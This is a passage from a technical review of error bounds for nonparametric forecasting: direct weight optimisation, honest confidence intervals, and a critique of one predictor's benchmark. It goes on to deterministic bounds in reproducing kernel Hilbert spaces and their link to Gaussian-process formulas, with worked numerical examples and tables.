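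In both papers, the misfits at different regressors can take any combination of values within their limits, so a function could be above its tangent at one point and far below it at the next. Roll and colleagues prove, under mild conditions, that the bound is then exact whatever the signs of the weights. But if the real function is smooth everywhere, these assumptions allow for functions that cannot occur. Armstrong and Kolesár (2016), in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression*, calculate that with common kernels, limiting the curvature everywhere instead of only the misfit from the tangent shortens confidence intervals at the edge of large data sets by 13 to 15%.

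Sacks and Ylvisaker's model also covers data with both bounded and random noise. The weights sum to 1, so if they are non-negative and every observation has the same misfit limit M, the limit on squared bias is M² however the forecaster spreads the weights. For a constant observed 100 times with σ = 1 and M = 0.1, equal weights give a mean squared error of at most 0.02, of which 0.01 is variance and 0.01 is squared bias. With a million observations, the bound would still be just above 0.01.

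Bai and Liu (2007), in *Recursive direct weight optimization in nonlinear system identification*, replaced mean squared error with a criterion based on probability. Their weights have an explicit formula, so the forecaster does not need to solve an optimisation problem at each step.

### Prior limits on the value and slope

Jones's example with a known slope range showed that dropping a reproduction condition can reduce the worst-case error. Roll, Nazin and Ljung, in *Local Modelling with A Priori Known Bounds Using Direct Weight Optimization*, work out when such knowledge helps. If the forecaster knows that f(0) is within δ of some guess, the weights no longer need to sum to 1, because the forecaster can put the missing weight on the guess. This adds δ times the missing weight to the bias limit.

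In the four-point example with L = 1 and δ = 1, the best solution puts a third of the weight on each inner observation and on the guess. The bias limit is 2/3 and the variance is 2/9, so the bound falls from 0.75 to 0.667. If δ is 1.5 or more, the best weights again sum to 1, so the guess has no effect. Roll and colleagues prove that there is always such a threshold when no observation lies at the forecast point, and a similar one for limits on the slope. With several inputs, a limit on the length of the slope vector turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, another convex problem that standard software can solve.

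### Small samples and time series

Roll tested the method on the function x² sin(2x), with regressors drawn at random between −2 and 2 and a noise variance of 1. L was 13, about the function's maximum curvature in this range. Roll compared the method with a local straight-line fit that used the Epanechnikov kernel and the best bandwidth for large samples. Each mean squared error below comes from 10,000 simulated data sets.

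| Observations | Forecast point | Local straight-line fit | Direct weight optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.142 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 0.229 | 0.179 |
| 20 | 0 | 26.9 | 0.318 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 9.55 | 0.509 |

The straight-line fit sometimes has only two observations within its bandwidth, both on the same side of the forecast point. It then extrapolates from them with large weights of opposite sign, which amplify the noise. In one such data set, its variance was 18.9, compared with 0.30 for direct weight optimisation, which used three more observations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the large-sample bandwidth is not meant for only 20 observations, and the forecaster in these tests knew L and σ. The example still illustrates why one should compute weights for the data at hand.

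Forecasting time series is harder because the regressors usually contain past outputs. The derivation above averages over the noise while holding the regressors fixed. If each regressor is the previous value of the series, fixing all the regressors also fixes every output except the last, and therefore almost all of the noise. Roll shows that the resulting error contains terms that cannot be calculated or bounded without knowing f. For such series, Roll recommends the criterion as a reasonable heuristic that carries no guarantee.

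The heuristic should work well in large samples. The observations with non-zero weights have regressors very close to the current one, but they usually come from widely separated times, so their regressors are only weakly correlated. An exception is a series that stays near an equilibrium, where regressors that are close in value may also be close in time. The deterministic bounds of the earlier sections avoid this problem because they hold for any noise within its limit, even if it depends on the regressors.

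### From mean squared error to a confidence interval

Chebyshev's inequality converts a bound on mean squared error into a range for f(0) that is valid for noise of any distribution. The probability that the error exceeds k in size is at most the mean squared error divided by k². With a bound of 0.75, the estimate is within √(0.75/0.05) = 3.87 of f(0) at least 95% of the time. This range is very wide for an estimate whose standard deviation is 0.71 and whose bias is at most 0.5.

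If the noise is normal, the forecaster can do much better. Donoho (1994), in *Statistical Estimation and Optimal Recovery*, studied how to estimate a single quantity, such as f(0), with such noise when the function belongs to a known convex class. A weighted sum of the observations plus a constant has a worst-case error within a few percent of the smallest that any rule, linear or not, can achieve.

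The proof also connects this problem with the theory of optimal algorithms for bounded noise. In both, the difficulty depends on how much two functions in the class can differ at the forecast point while giving almost the same data. Foucart and Paouris (2023), in *Near-Optimal Estimation of Linear Functionals*, use a somewhat different measure of error and show that linear rules remain nearly optimal for any noise whose density has a concave logarithm, such as uniform noise.

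Donoho also introduced confidence intervals whose length depends on the regressors, the noise variance and the assumed function class, but not on the outputs. Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, develop these intervals for regression. Let B be the worst-case bias of the estimate and s its standard deviation. The error is then normal with standard deviation s and a mean somewhere between −B and B. The 95% interval is

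estimate ± s · c(B/s)

where c(t) is the number that a normal variable with mean t and variance 1 stays within, in absolute value, 95% of the time. If t is zero, c is the familiar 1.96.

In the four-point example with L = 1, B is 0.5 and s is √0.5, or 0.707. The ratio B/s is also 0.707, which gives a c of about 2.36, so the interval is the estimate ± 1.67. If the observations at −1 and 1 are 3 and 4, the estimate is 3.5 and the interval runs from 1.83 to 5.17.

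| Method | Half-width | Lowest probability of containing f(0) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the bias: 1.96s | 1.39 | 89% |
| Armstrong and Kolesár: s · c(B/s) | 1.67 | 95% |
| Add the full bias: B + 1.96s | 1.89 | more than 95% |

Adding the full bias to 1.96s makes the interval wider than necessary, because the estimate cannot be biased upwards and downwards at once. If the bias is +0.5, nearly all the misses occur because the estimate is too high, so the forecaster can allow almost the whole 5% on that side instead of reserving 2.5% for misses in the other direction.

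Armstrong and Kolesár's rule for large samples is to replace 1.96 with 2.18 in the usual interval. It applies when the forecaster limits the second derivative and chooses the bandwidth that minimises the worst-case mean squared error, because B/s then approaches one half and c approaches 2.18. With only four observations, B/s is larger than one half. The rule would give ±1.54, which might contain f(0) only 93% of the time, so it is better to calculate B/s.

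Statisticians have more often dealt with bias by choosing a very small bandwidth, so that the bias is negligible, or by subtracting an estimate of it. Armstrong and Kolesár show that both approaches give longer intervals than fixed-length ones with the same coverage. The fixed-length intervals are about 30% shorter than intervals that subtract an estimate of the bias and allow for the uncertainty in that estimate.

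These intervals are "honest", meaning that they have at least the stated coverage for every function in the class. To construct them, the forecaster must choose L in advance. Armstrong and Kolesár prove that, without further restrictions on the function, estimating L from the data when the function looks smooth cannot make the intervals much shorter. Under a slope limit, for example, an interval that keeps its coverage for the whole class can be only about 4% shorter on average when the function is constant, even if it is designed to be shortest in that case. *Local Asymptotic Power of Honest Confidence Intervals*, a 2026 paper, traces this limitation to work by Low in 1997 and lists later uses of honest intervals in economics.

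One such use shows how much the smoothness limit can matter. Ludwig and Miller (2007) compared US counties on either side of a cutoff for help in applying to Head Start, a programme for young children, and found a large and significant effect on child mortality. Their confidence intervals did not account for possible bias in the local straight-line fit. When Armstrong and Kolesár allowed for this bias, they found much more uncertainty than originally reported, unless they assumed the underlying relation was almost exactly linear.

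The interval of ±1.67 is for f(0), the noise-free value of the function, so it leaves out the noise in the next observation, which has a variance of 1. If that noise is also normal and independent, the error in forecasting the next observation has a standard deviation of √1.5, or 1.22, and a bias of up to 0.5. The interval of ±1.67 would then contain the next observation only 79 to 83% of the time, depending on the bias. For 95% coverage, the same formula with the larger standard deviation gives ±2.59. With more data, the interval for f(0) can become arbitrarily narrow, but the 95% interval for the next observation can't be narrower than ±1.96.

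## A predictor that balances worst-case and random errors

Direct weight optimisation splits the error of each past observation into a misfit with a worst-case limit and noise with a known variance. Cadahía and Bravo treat the error as a single quantity and make two alternative assumptions about it, one deterministic and one random. They then use a tuning constant to choose weights between the solutions for the two assumptions.

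### Weights that minimise a variance bound

The linear program described earlier assumes that the approximation error of observation i never exceeds bᵢ = ε + c‖wᵢ − w‖ in size. In the random version, the approximation errors are independent with mean zero, and bᵢ limits their variance instead. The fresh noise has a variance of at most ε. For weights that satisfy the reproduction conditions, the error identity then gives

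variance of the forecast error ≤ b₁λ₁² + … + b_Nλ_N² + ε

Minimising this bound takes no optimisation software, because the best weights have an explicit form. We call them the variance weights:

μᵢ = r(wᵢ)·m / bᵢ

Here the n reproduction conditions determine m, a list of n numbers. The forecast matches that of a weighted least-squares fit that divides each squared residual by bᵢ. Usually every observation gets some weight.

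Using the same number b to limit both an error's size and its variance is odd. An error that averages zero and never exceeds b in size has a variance of at most b², so the limit on size implies the limit on variance only if b is at most 1. The choice also affects the weights in the fit. If one observation has four times the limit of another, its squared residual counts a quarter as much, but it would count a sixteenth as much if the variance limit were b².

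If all the limits are 1 in the series 2, 3.6, 4, 5, the variance weights are proportional to the regressors 2, 3.6 and 4. The weights are about 0.303, 0.546 and 0.607, and they give a forecast of 6.311, the same as the earlier least-squares forecast.

### Moving towards the worst-case weights

The final weights minimise the deterministic bound, but only among weights close to the variance weights:

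minimise |λ₁|b₁ + … + |λ_N|b_N

subject to λ₁r(w₁) + … + λ_N r(w_N) = r(w)

and |λ₁ − μ₁| + … + |λ_N − μ_N| ≤ τ

The tuning constant τ limits the total absolute change from the variance weights. With extra variables for the absolute values, the problem is again a linear program. The solution is the variance weights when τ is zero, and the purely deterministic weights when τ is large enough that the last constraint has no effect.

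| Constant τ | Weights | Bound on the function-value error | Variance bound before fresh noise | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.303, 0.546, 0.607 | 1.456 | 0.758 | 6.311 |
| 0.3 | 0.103, 0.546, 0.707 | 1.356 | 0.808 | 6.091 |
| 0.455 | 0, 0.546, 0.758 | 1.305 | 0.874 | 5.977 |
| 1.49 or more | 0, 0, 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.563 | 6.25 |

Taking weight from the observation with regressor 2 lowers the bound most for a given amount of change. Removing 0.2 at regressor 2 and adding 0.1 at regressor 4 still reproduces the current regressor, since 0.2 × 2 = 0.1 × 4. This uses up a τ of 0.3 and lowers the bound by 0.1. Once the weight at regressor 2 reaches zero, the program takes weight from regressor 3.6, where the same amount of change lowers the bound far less.

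The best argument for an intermediate constant is that τ = 0.455 gives about three quarters of the possible reduction in the worst-case bound, with about a seventh of the increase in the variance bound.

The constant also caps that increase. The variance bound rises by exactly

b₁(λ₁ − μ₁)² + … + b_N(λ_N − μ_N)²

which is at most τ² times the largest bᵢ. The cross terms cancel because both sets of weights reproduce the same regressor. At τ = 0.3, the cap is 0.09 and the actual rise is 0.05.

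The forecast need not lie between the two extremes. At τ = 0.455 it is 5.977, lower than both 6.311 and 6.25. The constant balances the weights, but the forecast also depends on the outputs they multiply.

The solution is also less sparse than the purely deterministic one. By the same argument as for the earlier linear program, there is always an optimal solution in which at most n + 1 weights are neither zero nor equal to their variance weights. For a small τ, most observations keep their variance weight.

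Combining deterministic and random assumptions about the error predates Cadahía and Bravo's work, though they present it as their innovation. Gegundez, Vasallo and colleagues, including Bravo, had already combined the two in *Combined Stochastic and Deterministic Interval Predictor* (2015) to forecast nonlinear systems from a weighted sum of stored outputs.

### Familiar methods as special cases

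With τ = 0 and a constant as the local model, the variance weights are proportional to 1/bᵢ and sum to 1. This is a Nadaraya-Watson predictor, which forecasts with a weighted average of past outputs, giving more weight to those whose regressors are closer to the current one. In the four-value series, the past regressors are 3, 1.4 and 1 away from the current one. With ε = 0 and c = 1, the weights are 0.163, 0.349 and 0.488, and the forecast is 4.42. Because the forecast is an average, it can't exceed the largest past output, 5, even though the series is rising.

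If the local model is a straight line with a constant term, τ = 0 gives local linear regression, a weighted line fit around the forecast point. If c is also zero, all observations have the same limit and the method becomes an ordinary least-squares autoregression.

These equivalences hold only for the kernel 1/(ε + c × distance). With ε = 0, doubling the distance halves the kernel value. Common kernels fall much faster. A Gaussian kernel at four bandwidths is about 0.0003 of its peak, and the Epanechnikov kernel is zero beyond one bandwidth. A forecaster could reproduce the Gaussian kernel by setting each bᵢ to the reciprocal of the kernel value, but that would assume the error limit grows exponentially with the square of the distance.

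### The benchmark

Cadahía and Bravo tested the predictor on five series: monthly airline passengers, yearly Canadian lynx trappings, the highest usable radio frequency in Washington each month, monthly US deaths from pneumonia and influenza, and monthly electricity supplied in Spain. The regressor was always the previous twelve values, with no constant term. They compared the predictor with three Nadaraya-Watson predictors and three local linear regressions, one of each type with an Epanechnikov, Gaussian and tricube kernel (the tricube also drops to zero at one bandwidth).

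They chose τ and each competing method's bandwidth by leave-one-out cross-validation on the first part of each series, forecasting each observation from the others and keeping the setting with the smallest average error. They then measured errors on the last part, which has 24 to 43 values in the four series whose split is clear. For the deaths series, they list 84 training values and 24 test values out of 132, which leaves 24 unaccounted for.

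They used two error measures. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) divides each error by the actual value. The symmetric version (SMAPE) divides it by the average of the actual value and the forecast. The table shows the test errors alongside those of the best of the six rivals in each case. This comparison favours the rivals because the best one is chosen after the test.

| Series | Steps ahead | τ chosen by MAPE / SMAPE | MAPE | Best rival's MAPE | SMAPE | Best rival's SMAPE |
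|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1 | 0.12 / 0.12 | 13.04 | 14.65 | 14.97 | 14.13 |
| Airline | 2 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 14.05 | 18.37 | 16.58 | 16.45 |
| Airline | 3 | 0 / 0 | 15.45 | 24.99 | 18.66 | 20.72 |
| Lynx | 1 | 0.01 / 0.06 | 5.09 | 4.86 | 5.13 | 4.94 |
| Lynx | 2 | 0 / 0.02 | 9.31 | 9.29 | 8.88 | 8.83 |
| Lynx | 3 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 12.49 | 11.20 | 11.73 | 11.40 |
| Radio | 1 | 0 / 0 | 6.70 | 6.98 | 6.89 | 6.74 |
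| Radio | 2 | 0.03 / 0 | 8.71 | 10.11 | 9.58 | 9.49 |
| Radio | 3 | 0 / 0 | 9.63 | 10.98 | 10.34 | 10.15 |
| Deaths | 1 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 11.89 | 17.63 | 12.06 | 16.38 |
| Deaths | 2 | 0.22 / 0.22 | 15.14 | 20.67 | 15.85 | 18.73 |
| Deaths | 3 | 0.08 / 0.08 | 15.11 | 20.81 | 15.71 | 19.07 |
| Electricity | 1 | 0.06 / 0.07 | 21.81 | 30.80 | 23.88 | 24.14 |
| Electricity | 2 | 0.26 / 0.25 | 24.32 | 34.48 | 26.22 | 26.74 |
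| Electricity | 3 | 0.09 / 0.09 | 21.80 | 35.24 | 24.51 | 26.50 |

The combined predictor had the lowest test error in 19 of the 30 comparisons. It won all six on the deaths data and all six on the electricity data, but none on the lynx data. It lost several comparisons by tiny margins, such as 9.31 against 9.29.

The combined predictor had the lowest training error in only 7 of the 30 comparisons, so a forecaster choosing a method by cross-validation error would rarely have chosen it. Its training errors were often average, but many of the other methods did much worse on the test data than in training. For one-step-ahead forecasts of airline passengers, for example, the MAPE of the Epanechnikov version of Nadaraya-Watson rose from 17.69 in training to 27.26 in the test, while the combined predictor's fell from 15.75 to 13.04.

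### What produced the gains

The results don't show that the worst-case part of the method helped. Cross-validation selected τ = 0, which leaves only the variance weights, in 8 of the 30 cases. The predictor won four of those eight, including its largest gain on the airline series, 15.45 against 24.99 three steps ahead. That gain must have come from the kernel or some other difference in the fit. Measuring what τ adds would require a comparison with τ = 0 on all the series, which Cadahía and Bravo did not report. They also did not report the value of τ at which the purely deterministic weights return, so it is unclear how close the largest selected constant, 0.5, is to that extreme.

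The results also depend heavily on the error measure. The combined predictor had the lower error in 12 of 15 comparisons on MAPE but only 7 of 15 on SMAPE. For one-step-ahead electricity forecasts, its lead shrinks from 21.81 against 30.80 on MAPE to 23.88 against 24.14 on SMAPE.

The likely explanation is that the predictor tended to forecast too low and its rivals too high. When a forecast is below the actual value, its percentage error is smaller under MAPE than under SMAPE. In all nine cases where both measures selected the same τ, and hence the same forecasts, the predictor's MAPE was below its SMAPE. On the monthly series, the local linear rivals that used the same bandwidth for both measures had a MAPE above their SMAPE. MAPE tends to favour low forecasts because a given error counts for more when the actual value is small. SMAPE penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that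 is too high by the same amount. The predictor lacks the constant term that local linear regression normally includes, which may have pulled its forecasts towards zero.

Percentages are also a poor choice for these data. Percentage errors need a meaningful zero, which is why they make no sense for temperatures in Celsius (see the textbook section *3.4 Evaluating forecast accuracy*). Cadahía and Bravo took logarithms of the airline passenger data and removed a linear trend before forecasting. Cadahía's doctoral thesis, *Prediction and interpretation of events through variable relevance analysis in machine learning* (Cadahía Delgado, 2022), contains the same trials, and its plots show airline forecasts between about 0 and 0.6 and electricity forecasts between 0.05 and 0.35. An error of 0.03 is 15% of 0.2, but if the detrending had left the same series one unit higher, it would be 2.5% of 1.2.

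Cadahía and Bravo cite Hyndman and Koehler (2006), *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, in support of measures that do not depend on scale. But Hyndman and Koehler recommend against both MAPE and SMAPE, which can be infinite or misleading when values are near zero. They propose dividing the errors by the average error of a naive forecast, which repeats the last value.

The benchmark included no naive forecast. *Forecast evaluation for data scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) warns against leaving out simple benchmarks, testing on a handful of series, and using MAPE for values between −1 and 1. For the four monthly series, the obvious naive forecast would be the value from twelve months earlier.

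Ordinary autoregression is missing too. Cadahía and Bravo count it as indirectly included because their predictor reduces to it when c = 0, but they kept c at 1 throughout. The lynx results suggest it would have done well. The logarithms of the lynx numbers span about 2.3, so any two regressors of twelve values each are at most about 8 apart in straight-line distance. Cross-validation selected bandwidths of 10 to 16 for the competing local linear predictors. At these bandwidths, even distant observations keep much of their weight, so the fits must have been close to an ordinary autoregression. At least one of these local linear predictors beat the combined predictor in all six lynx comparisons.

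### The bounds in the trials

All the trials used ε = 0 and c = 1. This setting is better read as a way of ranking observations by distance. Taken literally, ε = 0 means that the next observation has no fresh noise and equals the local model exactly, which is implausible for influenza deaths.

The value of c had no effect on the forecasts because, with ε at zero, it only rescales the bound. Changing c could make the bound ten times as wide or a tenth as wide without changing the test errors, so the accuracy of the forecasts is not evidence for any particular bound.

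Cadahía and Bravo did not report the bounds or count how often the errors exceeded them. Counting would have been easy, since the program minimises the bound at every step. A single error above its bound would have refuted the assumed limits. They cite a method by Bravo and colleagues for estimating unknown limits from past data, but did not apply it here.

### Problems with the variance formula

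The random assumption is that approximation errors are independent and average zero. This is reasonable for noise, but an approximation error also contains the misfit of the local model, which is systematic. If a function curves upwards, it lies above its tangent on both sides of the forecast point, so all the misfits are positive. Such errors do not cancel in an average, but the formula is correct only if they do. Jones and Roll avoid this mistake by adding up the worst-case misfits and averaging only the noise.

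The formula also treats the weights as fixed, although in an autoregression they depend on past noise. Roll found the same difficulty with direct weight optimisation, and a small example shows how it arises.

Take the rule that uses only the last step, and suppose the series has just moved from 4 to 4a + d, where the noise d is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The current regressor is 4a + d, so the weight that reproduces it is (4a + d)/4 = a + d/4. The noise part of the forecast is the weight times d:

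(a + d/4)·d = ad + d²/4

This is a + 0.25 when d is +1 and −a + 0.25 when d is −1, so its average is 0.25, although the formula assumes it is zero. The forecast is too high on average because positive noise raises the weight it is multiplied by, while negative noise lowers that weight.

### What survives tuning

If ε and c are correct and were fixed in advance, the deterministic bound still holds when the forecaster chooses τ by cross-validation. The bound applies to all weights that satisfy the reproduction conditions, whatever the noise values, so looking at the outputs before choosing τ does not invalidate it. The forecaster only has to calculate it from the weights actually used. In the four-value example, the bound is between 1.25 and 1.456 for the function value, depending on τ, and between 2.25 and 2.456 for the next observation.

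The variance bound lacks this protection. Cross-validation uses past errors to choose τ, so the weights depend on the noise even when the regressors are external inputs rather than past outputs.

If the forecaster also tunes ε and c for accuracy, the deterministic guarantee no longer holds either. For a given τ, the forecasts depend only on the ratio of ε to c, so cross-validation can at most find a good ratio, not the individual values of ε and c.

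Cross-validation is reliable only under certain conditions, even as a measure of typical accuracy. Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, show that the standard procedure is valid for purely autoregressive models if the model's errors are uncorrelated. When forecasting two or three steps ahead, the errors are generally correlated. For example, the errors of two consecutive three-step forecasts share two noise values, so they are correlated even if the model is perfect.

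A probabilistic guarantee can still hold after tuning if it covers every candidate at once. In *Prediction error quantification through probabilistic scaling*, Mirasierra, Mammarella and colleagues (2021) use random samples to calculate a bound that the absolute error stays below with a stated probability. They extend the method so that the bound is valid for every member of a finite family of predictors, such as those given by a grid of values for τ. The simplest version of the argument is to add up probabilities. If there are 50 candidate values and each one's bound has at most a 0.1% chance of being invalid, the chance that any bound is invalid is at most 5%, so the forecaster can pick whichever value performs best.

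## Bounds for functions in a kernel space

So far the forecaster has restricted the unknown function with a formula, a slope limit or a limit on its departure from a local model. With a kernel, the forecaster can limit both the function's size and its roughness using a single number.

### Kernels and norms

A kernel is a formula k(w, w′) that gives a number for any two regressors, usually a larger one the more alike they are. A common choice is the squared-exponential kernel:

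k(w, w′) = exp(−‖w − w′‖² / (2ℓ²))

The kernel equals 1 when the regressors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The forecaster chooses the length scale ℓ, which sets how quickly it falls.

With the second regressor fixed at v, k(w, v) is a function of w, a bump centred at v. Adding up bumps with different centres and weights gives more complicated functions:

f(w) = α₁k(w, v₁) + … + αₘk(w, vₘ)

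All such sums, and the functions they converge to, make up the kernel's function space, called a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The norm of f, ‖f‖, is the square root of the sum of αᵢαⱼk(vᵢ, vⱼ) over all pairs i and j. The kernel has to be positive semidefinite, which means this sum is never negative, whatever the centres and weights.

A single bump of height 1 has norm 1, and doubling a function doubles its norm. The norm also rises with roughness. If two regressors have a kernel value of 0.8 between them, the smallest norm among functions that equal 1 at both is about 1.05. If the function has to be 1 at one and −1 at the other, the smallest norm is about 3.16, and this minimum grows without limit as the two regressors move closer together.

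Other kernels give other kinds of functions. With one input and the kernel k(w, w′) = ww′, the space contains only the lines f(w) = aw, and the norm is |a|. The earlier series 2, 3.6, 4, 5 fits this case.

If the norm of f is at most Γ, then |f(w)| is at most Γ times the square root of k(w, w), even without any data. With the squared-exponential kernel, f therefore lies between −Γ and Γ everywhere.

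### One exact observation

Suppose f(w₁) = 1, the kernel value between w₁ and the forecast point w is 0.8, the kernel value at each point itself is 1, and the norm limit is 2. If f(w) has the value v, the smallest possible squared norm is

1 + (v − 0.8)² / 0.36

The first term, 1, is the squared norm of the smoothest function through the observation, which has the value 0.8 at w. The second term is the extra squared norm needed for the function to take a different value v at w, and its 0.36 is 1 − 0.8². The total can be at most 2² = 4, so v differs from 0.8 by at most 0.6 × √3, or about 1.04. The best forecast is 0.8, and the function value lies between −0.24 and 1.84 if the norm limit is right.

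Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, give the general formula for exact observations (this is Colin Jones, not the Lee Jones of earlier sections). Let s be the function with the smallest norm that passes through all the data. Then

|f(w) − s(w)| ≤ P(w) · √(Γ² − ‖s‖²)

P(w) is called the "power function" and equals 0.6 in the example. It depends only on the kernel and the regressors, and is zero at every past regressor. The outputs affect the width of the bound through ‖s‖. If fitting the data takes nearly all of the allowed norm, the function can vary little at w, so the bound is narrow. As with a limit on the sum of squared noise, a narrow bound may mean that the data nearly contradict the assumptions.

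With the squared-exponential kernel, the example gives these values at different distances from the observation:

| Distance from w₁ | Kernel value | Forecast | Half-width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.67ℓ | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.04 |
| 1.18ℓ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 2.15ℓ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.72 |
| Very far | 0 | 0 | 1.73 |

Far from the data, the forecast returns to zero and the half-width levels off, whereas under a slope limit the forecast stays at the last value and the half-width keeps growing. A forecaster with a trending series should therefore remove the trend first, or add a kernel whose function space contains straight lines.

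### From infinitely many functions to a convex program

When noise is at most ε, the forecaster wants the largest and smallest values of f(w) over all functions f with norm at most Γ that come within ε of every observation. Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021) prove in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that, for N observations at different regressors, this search needs only N + 1 unknowns rather than infinitely many.

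The constraints and the objective involve f only at the N past regressors and at w. Any function in the space is a weighted sum of the bumps centred at these N + 1 points plus a remainder that is zero at all of them. The squared norms of these two parts add up to the squared norm of the function. Dropping the remainder therefore doesn't change the function's values at these points and cannot increase its norm, so it is enough to search over weighted sums of the bumps.

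What is left to choose is the list c of function values at the N + 1 points, with the value at w last. If K is the matrix of kernel values between these points, and has an inverse, the smallest squared norm that goes with c is cᵀK⁻¹c. With the squared-exponential kernel, K always has an inverse when the points are all different. The upper end of the range is the solution of

maximise the last entry of c

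subject to cᵀK⁻¹c ≤ Γ²

and |cᵢ − yᵢ| ≤ ε for each past observation

The first constraint describes a solid ellipsoid, and each of the others describes a slab between two parallel planes. These sets are all convex, so standard software finds the global maximum. Minimising the same entry gives the lower end of the range. An actual function in the space reaches each end, so the range is exact, and its midpoint is again the best forecast.

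In the example, suppose the noise limit is 0.2, so that f(w₁) is some c between 0.8 and 1.2. For a given c, f(w) can be anything within 0.6√(4 − c²) of 0.8c. Its largest value is 0.96 + 0.96 = 1.92, at c = 1.2, and its smallest is 0.64 − 1.10 = −0.46, at c = 0.8. The forecast is the midpoint, 0.73, with a worst-case error of 1.19. If the target is the next observation, its noise raises the worst-case error to 1.39.

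As with linear models, a new observation cannot widen the range. At a past regressor, the range is at most 2ε wide, or at most ε wide if the observation there lies outside the range. Two observations at the same regressor with noise of +ε and −ε determine the function value there exactly.

The proof does not require independent noise or randomly chosen regressors, so the regressors can contain past outputs. However, the regressors must be known exactly, and Scharnhorst and colleagues leave uncertain regressors to future work.

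The function must also belong to the space, which for the squared-exponential kernel rules out any function with a kink. Maddalena and colleagues point out that this space contains functions arbitrarily close to any continuous function. However, the norm of the approximating function may have to be enormous. If the forecaster believes that some function within the norm limit comes within η of the real one, adding η to both the noise limit and the final bound keeps the guarantee valid.

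### Adding the two errors separately

An earlier method by Maddalena and colleagues avoids solving two optimisation problems per forecast. It adds two bounds, one on the error that would remain if the observations were exact and one on how far noise can shift the forecast. If the forecast comes from a curve that does not pass through the data, the method also adds that curve's distance from the one that does.

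In the example with noise, this gives 0.8 ± 1.26, or −0.46 to 2.06. The lower end is exact, but the upper end should be 1.92. The first error is largest when f(w₁) is 0.8, since that value requires the least norm, and the upward shift is largest when f(w₁) is 1.2. The sum adds these two maxima, although f(w₁) cannot be both 0.8 and 1.2.

Maddalena and colleagues applied the approach to two common methods. Kernel ridge regression minimises the squared residuals plus a penalty on the function's norm, and their version of support vector regression finds the function with the smallest norm that stays within ε of every observation. In a one-dimensional test with 20 observations, the ranges had an average width of 1.20 for kernel ridge regression and 1.35 for support vector regression, compared with 2.14 for an earlier bound by Hashimoto and colleagues. With 100 observations, the average widths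 were 0.73, 0.74 and 1.41.

Unlike the exact range, these bounds can widen with extra data. In the same test, they widened near the edges when the number of observations rose from 20 to 100. The forecaster can prevent this by intersecting the new range with the old one, since both are valid.

The bound also depends on where the data lie. With 625 observations of a function of two inputs, the average bound was 2.10 when the regressors lay on a regular grid and 3.60 when they were placed at random. Adding 44 observations along the boundary to the random set reduced its average bound to 2.66. A forecaster cannot choose a grid as an engineer running experiments can, because the regressors come from the series itself.

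### Gaussian-process formulas without probability

In Gaussian-process regression, the forecaster treats the unknown function f as random. Its values at any set of regressors have a joint normal distribution, and k(w, w′) is the covariance between the values at w and w′. The forecaster then uses the data to calculate a mean and a standard deviation for f(w).

The same standard deviation has a meaning that involves no randomness. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, with exact observations it equals the largest error that the mean can have over all functions of norm 1. To see why, take any weighted forecast λ₁f(w₁) + … + λ_N f(w_N) and calculate

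k(w, w) − 2 Σᵢ λᵢk(w, wᵢ) + Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢλⱼk(wᵢ, wⱼ)

For a random function with covariance k, this expression is the mean squared error of the forecast. For a fixed function with a norm of at most 1, it is the largest possible squared error. The same weights therefore minimise both errors. In the example without noise, the best weight is 0.8, and the expression equals 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36. Its square root is 0.6, the value found earlier.

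A user of Gaussian processes would multiply 0.6 by 1.96 and report a 95% interval of 0.8 ± 1.18. The guaranteed range, 0.8 ± 1.04, is narrower because the norm limit is a strong assumption. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 would widen the guaranteed range to 0.8 ± 1.70. Kanagawa and colleagues note that a function drawn from a Gaussian process almost never belongs to the kernel's own function space if that space has infinitely many dimensions. A function outside that space does not satisfy any norm limit, however large.

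The expression also gives an error bound for the weighted forecasts of earlier sections. With noise, the error is at most Γ times the square root of the expression, plus ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Minimising this bound over the weights is a convex problem. It needs no reproduction conditions, because the norm limit already keeps every function bounded. With a noise limit of 0.2, the best weight in the example is about 0.74, and the data-independent bound is 1.35. The bound falls to 1.19 once the forecaster uses the observed value.

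### Limited noise energy

Gaussian-process formulas also allow for noise with a variance σ². *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) shows that these formulas give exact worst-case bounds when the noise energy, the sum of the squared noise values, is at most some limit E.

They start from two constraints, ‖f‖² ≤ Γ² and d₁² + … + d_N² ≤ E, where the dᵢ are the noise values. Dividing the second by σ² and adding it to the first gives a single, weaker constraint:

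‖f‖² + (d₁² + … + d_N²)/σ² ≤ Γ² + E/σ²

Under this constraint the range for f(w) has an explicit form. It is the Gaussian-process mean plus or minus the standard deviation times a multiplier β, where

β² = Γ² + E/σ² − yᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹y

Here y is the list of observations, K contains the kernel values between past regressors only, and I is the identity matrix. The parameter σ² sets how much norm is equivalent to one unit of noise energy, and is no longer a variance.

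Since the combined constraint follows from the original two, the range is valid for every σ, even one chosen after looking at the data. Lahr and colleagues prove that the best σ for each end gives the exact bound. In the example, a noise limit of 0.2 on the single observation means E = 0.04:

| σ | Mean | Standard deviation | β | Range for f(w) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.769 | 0.620 | 2.010 | −0.48 to 2.02 |
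| 0.25 | 0.753 | 0.631 | 1.923 | −0.46 to 1.97 |
| 0.46 | 0.660 | 0.687 | 1.834 | −0.60 to 1.92 |
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.825 | 1.881 | −1.15 to 1.95 |

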